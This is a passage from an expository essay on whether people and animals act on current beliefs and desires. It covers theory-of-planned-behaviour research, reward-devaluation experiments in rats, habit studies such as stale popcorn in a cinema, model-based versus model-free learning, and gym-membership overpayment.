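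This is good evidence that vague questions caused much of the early failure. But specific questions have a drawback. A general attitude would be useful because it might predict many acts, while the most specific question comes close to asking a woman what she is going to do. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) reports that no meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) has yet tested how much matching the questions matters across health behaviours.

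### A belief-desire model in a questionnaire

Ajzen and Fishbein built their answer into the theory of reasoned action, which Ajzen later extended into the theory of planned behaviour. The theory starts from three sets of beliefs. A person has beliefs about what the act will lead to, about whether other people approve of it, and about what would help or hinder them. Each belief has a weight, and the weighted sums give an attitude $A$, a sense of social pressure $N$ and a sense of control $C$:

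$$A = \sum_i b_i e_i \qquad N = \sum_j n_j m_j \qquad C = \sum_k c_k p_k$$

Here $b_i$ is how likely the person thinks outcome $i$ is, and $e_i$ is how good or bad they think it would be. In the same way, $n_j$ is how far they think person $j$ approves, and $m_j$ is how much they want to comply with that person. Finally, $c_k$ is how strongly they expect to face circumstance $k$, and $p_k$ is how much it would help or hinder. These produce an intention $I$, and intention and control produce behaviour $B$:

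$$I = w_1 A + w_2 N + w_3 C \qquad B = v_0 + v_1 I + v_2 C$$

The attitude formula closely resembles expected utility, but its inputs come from questionnaire answers instead of choices among bets. Expected utility theory also compares all the available options, while the theory of planned behaviour usually scores one act on its own. The theory doesn't fix the weights $w$ and $v$. Researchers estimate them from the data for each behaviour, so the theory can fit a group that ignores social pressure as easily as one that is guided mostly by it.

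Suppose Anna and Ben are each thinking of cycling to work next week. They rate the likelihood of three outcomes from 1 to 7 and the value of each from −3 to 3. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Getting fitter | 6 × 3 = 18 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Arriving sweaty | 5 × (−2) = −10 | 5 × (−1) = −5 |
| Saving money | 7 × 1 = 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| **Sum** | **15** | **19** |

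Ben appears keener, but a researcher could just as well have numbered the likelihood scale from −3 to 3, which would subtract 4 from each likelihood. Anna's sum would then be 6 − 2 + 3 = 7 and Ben's 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, so Anna would appear keener although neither had changed an answer. The problem arises because questionnaire answers such as "fairly likely" have no natural zero. Ramsey's method avoids it by yielding probabilities, which do.

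Researchers often measure the overall attitude directly, for example by asking people to rate "my cycling to work next week" from bad to good. Armitage and Conner found an average correlation of 0.50 between these ratings and the sums of beliefs times values, so the sums capture at most part of the attitude.

Say that Anna's direct ratings, from 1 to 7, are 6 for attitude, 5 for social pressure and 3 for control, because the route is hilly. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, her intention is

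$$I = 0.5 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 3 = 4.7$$

If $v_0$ is −1, $v_1$ is 0.6 and $v_2$ is 0.2, the theory predicts

$$B = -1 + 0.6 \times 4.7 + 0.2 \times 3 \approx 2.4 \text{ days}$$

If a friend lends her an electric bicycle and her sense of control rises to 6, her intention rises to 5.9 and the forecast rises to about 3.7 days. This second forecast is more interesting because it predicts the effect of a change in belief.

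### What the correlations mean for one person

Armitage and Conner pooled 185 studies published up to the end of 1997. Attitude, social pressure and control explained 39% of the variance in intention, and intention and control explained 27% of the variance in behaviour. Social pressure was the weakest predictor of intention. Only 63 tests measured later behaviour. The model explained 31% of the variance in behaviour when people reported it themselves, but only about 20% when researchers observed it or took it from records. Self-reports can make the theory look more accurate than it is. In one study of tax evasion, people's attitudes correlated with what they said they had done, but not with the official documents.

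McEachan and colleagues (2011) reviewed 237 tests on health behaviours, all of which measured behaviour after intention. The theory explained about 19% of the variance in behaviour, lower than the 44% it explained in intention. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines that review with five others, two of them from 2024. Across 465 tests, the average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.42, or 18% of the variance. The next table shows how this correlation varied. The last column shows how well intention predicts behaviour among people who behaved alike in the past, and in most rows it is based on fewer tests.

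| Behaviour | Tests | Correlation with intention | Variance explained | Correlation allowing for past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (2024) | 25 | 0.58 | 34% | 0.30 |
| Child health | 15 | 0.49 | 24% | 0.27 |
| Condom use | 41 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.38 |
| Exercise | 60 | 0.42 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Various (2024) | 87 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.15 |
| Health in general | 237 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.23 |

The model also does well for driving in a separate meta-analysis, *Predicting risky driving behaviours using the theory of planned behaviour*. Somoray, White and colleagues report that it explained 36% to 48% of the variance in speeding, keeping to the limit and distracted driving.

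Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so explaining 27% of it means that the model's squared errors are, on average, 27% smaller than those from guessing the average for everyone. It doesn't mean that the model predicts 27% of people correctly. The model's typical error is only about 15% smaller, because the square root of 0.73 is about 0.85. If guessing the average number of cycling days were typically wrong by 1.5 days, the model would be wrong by about 1.3.

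The gain can be even smaller for acts that people either do or don't do. Suppose 60 out of 100 people intend to have a screening test, and they and the other 40 behave as follows.

| | Went | Didn't go |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to go | 30 | 30 |
| Didn't intend to go | 4 | 36 |

The correlation in this example is 0.41, which is typical. Predicting that everyone will do what they intend is right 66 times out of 100, no more often than predicting that nobody will go. Intentions are still informative, because people who intend to go are five times as likely to go as those who don't, but we can't use them to predict which of the 60 people who intend to go will do so.

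The table is invented, but its pattern is realistic. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Most of the mismatch comes from people who intend to act but don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". People who act without having intended to account for much less of it. In these studies, people's statements that they won't do something are much more reliable than their statements that they will.

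A correlation between intention and behaviour also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has run every week for years will say she intends to run and then do so, perhaps out of habit. Allowing for past behaviour reduces the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.22. But this adjustment may be too large. If she ran last year because she wanted to, and runs this year because she still wants to, it removes some of the influence of intention that the theory predicts. Conner and Norman add that past and future behaviour may correlate partly because researchers measure them with the same kind of question.

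### What happens when intentions change

Experiments can avoid this problem. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group and succeeded in strengthening the treated group's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both are normally distributed, the average treated person would have a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group and do more of the behaviour than about 64%.

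Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that people's intentions control their behaviour less than correlational studies had suggested, but the averages alone don't show this. An earlier review of 422 studies had found a correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. If that correlation were entirely causal, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour by 0.35 standard deviations (0.66 × 0.53), which is almost exactly the observed increase.

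A better reason for caution is that Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which behaviour rose by 0.20 standard deviations although intentions rose by only 0.07. The treatments must have done something else, such as making people more confident or reminding them to act. If we subtract these results from those of the other experiments, an extra 0.59 of intention goes with an extra 0.16 of behaviour, a ratio of about 0.27. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. But the ratio is close to the correlation of 0.22 that remains after allowing for past behaviour, and both figures suggest that intentions have a real but modest effect on behaviour.

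Conner and Norman describe two other reviews with broadly similar results. In a review of 25 experiments on diet and exercise, intention rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. In a review of 11 experiments on exercise alone, intention rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

Norman and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment with new students at British universities. About a month before the students started, the researchers sent a randomly chosen group of them messages against binge drinking based on the theory. This group had weaker intentions to binge than the others, and reported drinking less and bingeing less often over their first six months at university.

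Experiments that try to change people's attitudes come closer to testing beliefs and desires themselves. In 87 interventions that improved attitudes to an act by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, intention rose by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38. The change in intention accounted for only part of the change in behaviour, which is evidence against the simplest form of the theory, in which attitudes affect behaviour only through intention. The belief-desire account can allow that a person who likes something more will sometimes do it without having formed an intention in advance.

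### Between intending and doing

Some intentions fail to predict behaviour because people change them before acting. In one study that Conner and Norman report, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among people with unstable ones. An observer who measures Anna's intention in January and her cycling in June needs the auxiliary assumption that she hasn't changed her mind. Measuring her intention twice tests that assumption without relying on whether she cycles.

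Others want to act but can't, or find it harder than they expected. Across 39 tests of ten health behaviours, Hagger and Hamilton found that intentions predicted behaviour better among people who felt more in control. People in poorer circumstances are less likely to carry out their health intentions, probably because the same plan takes them more time, money or effort. A questionnaire about perceived control won't detect this extra difficulty if people underestimate it.

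People also forget their intentions. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intention after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when the experimenters divided their attention. Other people have habits that compete with their intentions, or give in to immediate rewards (present bias).

One remedy is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Anna would tie an action to a specific moment: "If I finish breakfast, then I will put on my cycling shoes." She could make a second plan for an obstacle, such as rain. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, people who made such plans outperformed those who only formed an intention by 0.65 standard deviations. This effect is larger than that of the experiments that strengthened intentions, although the two reviews cover different tasks and outcomes.

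Making the plan keeps the chosen moment in mind, so people notice it when it comes. It also links the moment to the response, so they begin the response with little deliberation, much as they would a habit. Recording progress also helps. Across 138 interventions, getting people to check their progress much more often improved their behaviour by 0.40 standard deviations.

These results show that the simple law that people do what they believe will get them what they want is incomplete. Two people may be equally keen to take a pill and equally sure that it will help, yet the one who has decided to take it after brushing her teeth is more likely to do so. A defender of the law could say that forgetting falls under "other things equal". This defence can be tested, because experimenters can make forgetting more or less likely and predict the effect. Still, a forecast based only on what these two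 people wanted and believed about the pill would miss a large and fairly reliable difference between them.

### Links that may be true by definition

Some critics make a deeper objection, that all this research tests claims that are true by definition. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund argued that much of psychology does this, like a researcher who interviews a thousand bachelors and reports that they are all unmarried. If someone still intends to cycle this morning, remembers it, is able to, and nothing stops her, then she at least tries to cycle. If she didn't try, we would say that she hadn't really intended to, or that one of the conditions had failed. Smedslund thought it was a mistake to collect data on this principle, because it follows from what "intend" means.

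In a related argument, Werner Greve claimed in 2001 that a movement counts as an action only if someone does it intentionally. If the driver's raised arm is a signal only because he means to signal, his intention is part of what makes it a signal and can't also be a separate cause of it.

Davidson had already answered this kind of argument. How we describe two events can make a statement about them true by definition, but it doesn't affect whether one caused the other. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but something, perhaps a dropped match, still caused the fire. Likewise, we can describe the driver's action as his arm going up and ask whether it would have gone up without the intention. Greve's argument therefore gives researchers a reason to describe behaviour in neutral terms, as a clinic's record of who attended does, but it doesn't show that intentions can't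 be causes.

Jane Ogden's 2003 objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns the questionnaires. She examined 47 studies that used the theory of planned behaviour or similar models, and found that when a prediction failed, researchers tended to blame the measures or the sample and keep the theory. She also argued that many of the confirmed predictions were true by definition, because the questions overlap in meaning. For example, someone who says that cycling next week would be good and that she is confident she can do it has already partly expressed an intention to cycle.

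Data from Armitage and Conner fit this suspicion. They separated studies that measured wanting ("I want to do this") from studies that measured intending ("I intend to do this"). Attitude, social pressure and control, measured in the same questionnaires, explained 54% of the variance in wanting but only 32% in intending. Yet wanting predicted behaviour less well than intending did. Only six studies measured wanting, and only three of those followed up behaviour, so this evidence is tentative.

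Ogden's last criticism was that questionnaires may create the thoughts they are meant to measure, and there is evidence that they sometimes do. Conner and Norman report that just asking people how much they would regret not using a sports centre or not attending cervical screening made their intentions better predictors of whether they went.

Ajzen and Fishbein replied in 2004 that relations which are true by definition should produce near-perfect correlations, apart from measurement error. The actual correlations are moderate and differ from one behaviour to another. Ajzen and Fishbein also argued that evidence could refute the theory, since a study could find that attitude, social pressure and control fail to predict intention.

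This reply works well for the link between intention and behaviour. We cannot work out from the meanings of the words that people carry out about half their intentions, or that a plan about breakfast will help. Smedslund's principle may be true by definition when all its conditions hold, but how often they hold is a matter of fact, which the studies measure.

The reply works less well for the link between attitude and intention. Answers to two questions that overlap in meaning can still correlate only moderately because of measurement error. A correlation of about 0.5 between attitude and intention could therefore reflect a real influence, overlapping questions, or both.

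David Trafimow argued in 2009 that the critics were wrong for a different reason, because parts of the theory had made risky predictions and some of these had failed. One example is the idea that an attitude is a single thing. Conner and Norman find that people's ratings of an act as pleasant and as beneficial have separate effects, and that pleasantness predicts behaviour much better. In one meta-analysis the correlations with behaviour were 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.10 for benefit, each controlling for the other. Fishbein and Ajzen later treated the two as components of one overall attitude. That is a reasonable repair, but a general question about whether exercise is "good" still won't distinguish someone who enjoys it from someone whose doctor recommends it.

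### Whether to retire the theory

In a 2014 editorial, "Time to retire the theory of planned behaviour", Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares complained that the theory leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained, neglects unconscious influences, and has had little success in the few experiments that have tested it. They also pointed out that people's beliefs, age and circumstances sometimes predict behaviour even after allowing for intention, although the theory says that intention should already reflect their influence.

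Ajzen replied in 2015 that the theory was "alive and well, and not ready to retire". He said it doesn't assume people are rational, since false or biased beliefs can still guide what they do. An intervention that doesn't change behaviour may have targeted the wrong beliefs or failed to change the beliefs it targeted.

Ajzen's point about rationality is correct and applies to the belief-desire account as a whole. His defence of the theory against failed interventions is legitimate only if someone measures the beliefs. Otherwise it is like explaining away a failed prediction by saying that Jones can't really have wanted the money. The reviews of experiments that changed attitudes or intentions meet this condition, because they include only treatments that measurably changed them. Most of these reviews find that behaviour changes too.

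Sniehotta's team were right that the theory is incomplete. Hagger and Hamilton, who defend it, report that habit predicts behaviour independently of intention. They also say that their analysis of 87 studies that followed people over time supported the theory's causal claims and found little sign of influence in the opposite direction. Those data are correlational, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

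Questionnaires have hardly tested how beliefs and values combine into an attitude, though this is also a factual question. According to the theory, Anna multiplies her beliefs by her values, so learning that cycling saves money should affect her more if she cares more about money. As her scores and Ben's showed, the result of testing this can depend on how a researcher numbers the scale. An experimenter could avoid this problem, and the overlapping questions, by not asking about cycling. She could find out from the payroll which of a company's staff are short of money, tell a random half of the staff that cyclists will get £5 a day, and then count the bicycles in the rack.

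## Whether action follows current desire: experiments that devalue the reward

The payroll experiment would change what people believe cycling will get them. An experimenter could also change how much they want that reward. Psychologists have done both with laboratory rats, because they can control everything a rat learns about a lever and the food it delivers. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the everyday explanation that a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that food will follow.

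A simpler explanation is also possible: each time food followed a press, it may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. The rat would then press whenever it saw the lever, without expecting anything. As long as the food is good and the lever works, this rat behaves like one that wants food and believes that pressing produces it.

### The belief and desire criteria

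The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell the two apart in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). An act meets their desire criterion if it depends on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, and their belief criterion if it depends on whether the animal believes the act causes the outcome. So if a rat presses a lever because it wants the food, spoiling the food should make it press less at once, before pressing has ever brought it spoiled food. If it presses because it believes that pressing produces food, it should also press less once pressing no longer does.

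These tests need artificial situations. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, point out that evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so behaviour that doesn't depend on beliefs will often look sensible there. In their example, a pigeon learns that a light signals food, and the experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks at the light. The pigeon eventually stops pecking. Food then follows the light again, which makes the light attractive, so the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

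Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had argued that an animal in this kind of experiment might go on believing that approaching the food works if it still gets food on, say, 30% of trials. Heyes and Dickinson answer that such a belief can't explain why the pigeon starts pecking again just after the trials in which *not* pecking got it the food.

### Spoiling a rat's food

Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment of this kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and repeated this until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also received pellets and injections, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less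 than the others.

The final test must be run without pellets. If pressing still produced them, a rat that had learned only a link between lever and movement would press, eat something it now disliked, and press less as the link weakened, without any desire for the food being involved. When no pellets come, pressing gradually declines in both groups, but the test can't teach the rats anything about the spoiled pellets. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from combining two things they learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

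An experiment on brain damage shows why it matters to test animals without reward. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a region of rats' brains that processes taste, and then let the rats eat their fill of one food. The damage made the rats less likely to cut back on working for that food, but only when they were tested without reward. The experimenters would have missed this effect if they had tested the rats only with food present.

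A later design compares each rat with itself. The rat learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution, and then has as much as it wants of one of the two foods. If it then favours the action that produces the other food, general fullness or sickness can't be the reason, because either would affect both actions.

To test the belief criterion, experimenters leave the food as it was and start giving it away. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, in which a trained rat starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. Researchers measure the connection between act and outcome as

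$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

If a press has a 60% chance of producing food and waiting has no chance, $\Delta P$ is 0.6. If free food raises the chance after waiting to 60% as well, $\Delta P$ is zero and the rat gains nothing by pressing. Rats press less after such a change.

A rat can also fail the desire test because the experimenter hasn't changed its desire. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that when rats trained hungry were tested well fed, the change made no detectable difference to how much they pressed the lever unless they had already eaten the pellets while well fed. Apparently a rat has to find out that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach before this affects how hard it works for them. Heyes and Dickinson describe a similar result with thirst, and accept that no single experiment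 is decisive, since a negative result may mean only that the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that letting the rat taste the food in the new state will change the result, as it does.

### What overtraining does

Rats given much more training often keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, which researchers call a habit. The usual explanation is that rats press to get the food early in training, but repetition gradually links the surroundings to the movement until the surroundings alone can trigger it.

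Extensive training doesn't always make an action insensitive to devaluation, as Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. The kind of training seems to matter as well as the amount. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note that the experiments that succeeded in producing habits gave rats only one action and one reward. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available after a certain time than when it comes after a certain number of presses. This is probably because pressing faster earns hardly any more food in the timed version, so the rat has less experience of its pressing making a difference.

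### Stale popcorn

The best-known experiment of this kind in people took place in a campus cinema. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave 98 cinema-goers a free box of popcorn and a bottle of water and asked them to rate film trailers. The researchers randomly assigned people to get popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. After 15 minutes of trailers, they collected the boxes and weighed what was left. Another 60 people did the same in a campus meeting room, but with music videos instead of trailers.

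Everyone disliked the stale popcorn, including people who said they often ate popcorn at the cinema. Yet in the cinema these habitual eaters ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate only about half as much stale as fresh.

In a second study, all 89 participants sat in the cinema, but the popcorn box had a handle that kept one hand busy. Participants in half the sessions had to eat with their left hand, and the rest with their right. Habitual eaters again ate as much stale popcorn as fresh when they used their usual hand, but ate less stale popcorn than fresh when they used the other.

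The table shows the percentage of the box people ate when the popcorn was fresh, minus the percentage they ate when it was stale. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Condition | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10* |
| Meeting room | 11* | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12* | 1* | −9* |
| Cinema, other hand | 0* | 6 | 13* |

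In one way this is a stricter test than the rat experiments. The rats never received the devalued food for pressing, whereas the cinema-goers tasted the stale popcorn with every handful and kept eating.

The statistical evidence is not very strong. In the first study, habitual eaters in the cinema ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn, but the study was too small to tell whether that was chance. The finding that the effect of staleness depends on both habit and situation only just reached significance in each study (p = 0.043 and p = 0.029). Neal and colleagues also excluded people who refused the popcorn or ate none of it, some of whom may have been reacting to its taste. They asked about past popcorn eating after the trailers, when people who had just emptied a box might well have described themselves as regular popcorn eaters.

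The belief-desire account could explain why habitual eaters ate stale popcorn if they wanted something other than the taste, such as having popcorn as part of a trip to the cinema. Some evidence supports this. Habitual eaters were more likely than others to prefer "part of the movie experience" as a description of eating popcorn over chewing or putting food in their mouths. However, which hand they used affected their eating but not their preference for such descriptions. Someone who wants popcorn for the sake of the occasion should still want it when eating with the other hand.

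A defender of the belief-desire model could reply that eating with the non-dominant hand is awkward, and that people want stale popcorn enough to make a little effort for it, but not that much. The experiment doesn't rule this out. A further study could let people eat with their usual hand but tell them beforehand that they will be charged a few cents at the end for what they eat. If the defender is right, habitual eaters should then eat less of the stale popcorn. Making people ask for each handful would also discourage eating, but it might interrupt the habit.

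### Trying to produce habits in the laboratory

Neal and colleagues studied habits that people already had. To show that repetition causes habits, researchers have to create them, as they do in rats. This has proved surprisingly hard in people, and until 2018 only one published experiment had done it. In that 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

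De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar habit through extra practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would get no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and extra practice made no significant difference. Replacing the shocks with loud noises and increasing practice to 96 trials per signal did not produce a habit either.

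Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment as closely as possible. In New York, participants with one day of training pressed about 1,900 times on average, and those with three days pressed about 8,600 times. Afterwards, both groups pressed faster for the snack they still wanted and more slowly for the one they had just eaten their fill of. The difference between these changes was 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three, so longer training, if anything, made people slightly more sensitive to what they wanted.

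Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the belief instead of the desire. Fifty students could respond once a second when they saw a shape on a screen. In training, each response had a 60% chance of earning coins and waiting earned nothing. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute rounds over three days and another in six. The experimenters then gave coins in 90% of the seconds in which the student did not respond, so that doing nothing paid better. Students had been responding about 90% of the time, but this fell to 36% for the less practised shape and 38% for the more practised one. Two further experiments also found no effect of practice.

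Students differed widely around these averages, and many misjudged the new odds. A student who keeps responding every second never finds out that waiting is now rewarded, so their persistence may come from a false belief they have had no chance to correct. An observer who saw only the responses could easily mistake this persistence for a habit.

*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found that patients with the disorder could say accurately how much their responses influenced the outcome, yet responded more than healthy people did when the influence was weak. Habit might explain this, but so might weak control by goals, even if the patients' habits are no stronger than anyone else's. De Wit and colleagues think weak control by goals is the better explanation for such results in compulsive patients. The patients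 could also have been responding just in case, like the teacher in Milgram's experiment who doubted the shocks were real but wouldn't take the chance.

Two more recent methods have had some success. In 2023, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported that people who trained longer on a phone game adjusted less when its reward lost its value. Yet the most engaged players, who had practised most and earned the most rewards, were more likely to keep adjusting. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, from January 2025, a single session of about an hour was enough to reveal inflexible responses. But the first version of that task excluded about half of the participants, and a revised version about 30%. Nobody had yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the task also have stronger habits in daily life.

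The laboratory failures don't show that human habits are rare. Regular cinema-goers may have eaten popcorn in the same kind of seat for years, and they were watching trailers as they ate. But the Cambridge students had practised with the pedals for only one session, and the experimenters had just told them that one wrist would get no more shocks. A person who is paying attention and knows that the outcome has changed can probably override a lot of practice. If so, predicting people's actions from their current wants and beliefs should work best when they are attending to what they do, and worst when they are distracted in a familiar place.

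### Working out consequences or storing values

Researchers often describe the difference between goal-directed action and habit using two kinds of learning algorithm. A *model-based* learner knows what each act leads to and how much it wants each result, and works out the value of an act when it has to choose. This is essentially the expected utility calculation. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each act, a running record of how well the act has turned out, and picks the act with the highest number. This takes less computation, but an act's number changes only when the learner tries that act again.

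Suppose a rat starts at a junction. The left corridor leads to a room where pressing a lever delivers sugar, and the right corridor to one where pressing a lever delivers grain. Sugar is worth 10 to the rat and grain is worth 6. After long training, a model-free rat has stored a value of 10 for going left and 6 for going right. A model-based rat works out the same values by thinking ahead, so both rats go left.

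Now the experimenter takes the rat home and makes it ill after eating sugar, so that sugar is worth 0.

| Learner | Value of left | Value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0 | 6 | Right |
| Model-free | 10 | 6 | Left |

The model-based rat goes right on its very first trial. The model-free rat goes left, because nothing has happened at the junction to change its numbers. It then has to learn from experience, one step at a time. Suppose it moves each stored number halfway towards what it finds next:

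$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{what it finds} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

For going left, "what it finds" is the stored value of the lever in the sugar room, which is still 10 on the first trip. So the value of going left stays at 10, while the lever's value falls to 5 when the rat tastes the sugar. On the second trip, the value of going left falls to 7.5 and the lever's to 2.5. On the third, the value of going left falls to 5, below the 6 for going right. The rat therefore goes left three times for food it doesn't want, and turns right on the fourth trip.

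The same maze can test beliefs. Suppose the rat still likes sugar, but the experimenter swaps the foods, then places the rat in each room to show it the change, without letting it walk there. The model-based rat now expects sugar on the right and goes right. The model-free rat has learned new values for the levers but not for the corridors, so it goes left and gets grain.

A purely model-free rat would keep pressing for the devalued reward after any amount of training, so the rats that stopped after moderate training must have had something closer to a model. Whether human habits are model-free is less certain. In an exploratory analysis, the 2023 phone study found that model-free learning was associated with adjusting to the reward's loss of value, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Model-based learning was related to neither adjusting nor persisting. A habit may instead be a link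 between a situation and an action that strengthens with repetition and keeps no record of how good the results were.

### What habits owe to earlier goals

The belief-desire account has passed a demanding test in these experiments. Moderately trained rats and most people in laboratory studies change what they do when an experimenter changes what they want, often before they could have learned to from experience. Overtrained rats do not change what they do, and some people eating popcorn probably don't either.

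One reply is that habits serve goals too. As Neal and colleagues say, habits probably form because people repeat acts that get them what they want. A man who always eats popcorn at the cinema began because he liked it, and the habit saves him from deciding each time. On this view, beliefs and desires still explain his eating, but they are the ones he had when the habit formed.

That plausibly explains why he has the habit, but it implies that the habit no longer depends on what he wants now. If he eats the stale popcorn because he used to enjoy fresh popcorn, his present dislike of it doesn't predict what he will do. How often he has eaten popcorn there and which hand is free would be better predictors. The law that people do what they believe will get them what they want is about current desires, so its prediction is wrong in this case.

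The defender could instead say that the account covers only intentional actions, and that eating out of habit isn't fully intentional. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, makes the less drastic claim that purposive actions come in at least two kinds because no single model fits them all. Either position is reasonable, but it protects the account only if we can tell which acts are habits before seeing whether they follow desire. Otherwise any failed prediction could be excused by calling the act a habit. Researchers could identify habits in advance by asking people, a week before the film, how often they eat popcorn at the cinema, and recording then their predictions of who will finish a stale box.

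## Acting against one's own stated preference: gym memberships and commitment contracts

People who join a gym have usually told themselves, and often others, that they want to exercise, whereas the habitual popcorn eaters never said beforehand that they wanted to leave stale popcorn uneaten. Yet many gym members stay at home. Their behaviour goes further than the ordinary gap between intention and behaviour, because they were serious enough about exercising to pay for it.

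### What members paid for

In the best-known study of this, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Staff swiped a member's card at every visit, so the economists could compare what members had bought with what they used. At two of the clubs, the main options without an employer subsidy were as follows.

| Contract | Price | How it ends |
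|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $70 to $85 a month | Renews until the member cancels in person or in writing |
| Annual | Ten monthly fees, in advance | Expires after a year |
| Ten-visit pass | $100 | Runs out after ten visits |

The study tracked 866 people who took a monthly contract and paid more than $70 a month for it. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 a visit with the pass. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined early in the study, the average monthly member spent $1,423 in total, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

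Nobody had asked the New England club members how often they expected to go, so DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. The health-club users among them expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, while the average in the New England clubs was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a $75 fee works out at about $8 a visit, so the monthly contract would have been a good buy for anyone who believed that forecast.

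This compares the hopes of one group with the behaviour of another. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, avoided the problem by surveying 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest and then tracking their visits. On average, members expected to go 11.5 times over the next four weeks if they were not paid to go. Those randomly assigned to receive no payment went 7.2 times.

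### Why they overpaid

Overconfidence is only one possible reason for buying the wrong contract. A member might know that she tends to skip the gym and buy a membership to make herself go, since each visit then costs her nothing extra. She might forget to cancel, dislike paying at the door, or have been persuaded by a salesman. The table shows which of these explanations would account for the main findings.

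| Explanation | Overpaying from the start | Forecasts twice too high | Slow cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence about one's future acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying a membership to make oneself go | Yes | No | No |
| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes |
| Dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sales pressure | Yes | No | Yes |

On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. A fifth of members took at least four months. Someone who bought a membership because she knew her own weaknesses would also know that she puts off chores. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that she would cancel within about five days, on average, after she stopped going.

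Forgetting to cancel can't explain why people paid too much in months when they were still going to the gym. And people who knew they were forgetful should have preferred the annual contract, which expires automatically, yet about nine in ten members chose the monthly one. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, but after 14 months they were 17% more likely than comparable annual members to still be enrolled.

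Sales pressure is harder to rule out than ignorance of the alternatives. Members of one health insurance plan had information from their insurer that they could pay $6 a visit, but those who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. They didn't choose the contract out of ignorance, but a salesman could have pressed them into it, though he couldn't have influenced the forecasts made in the mall.

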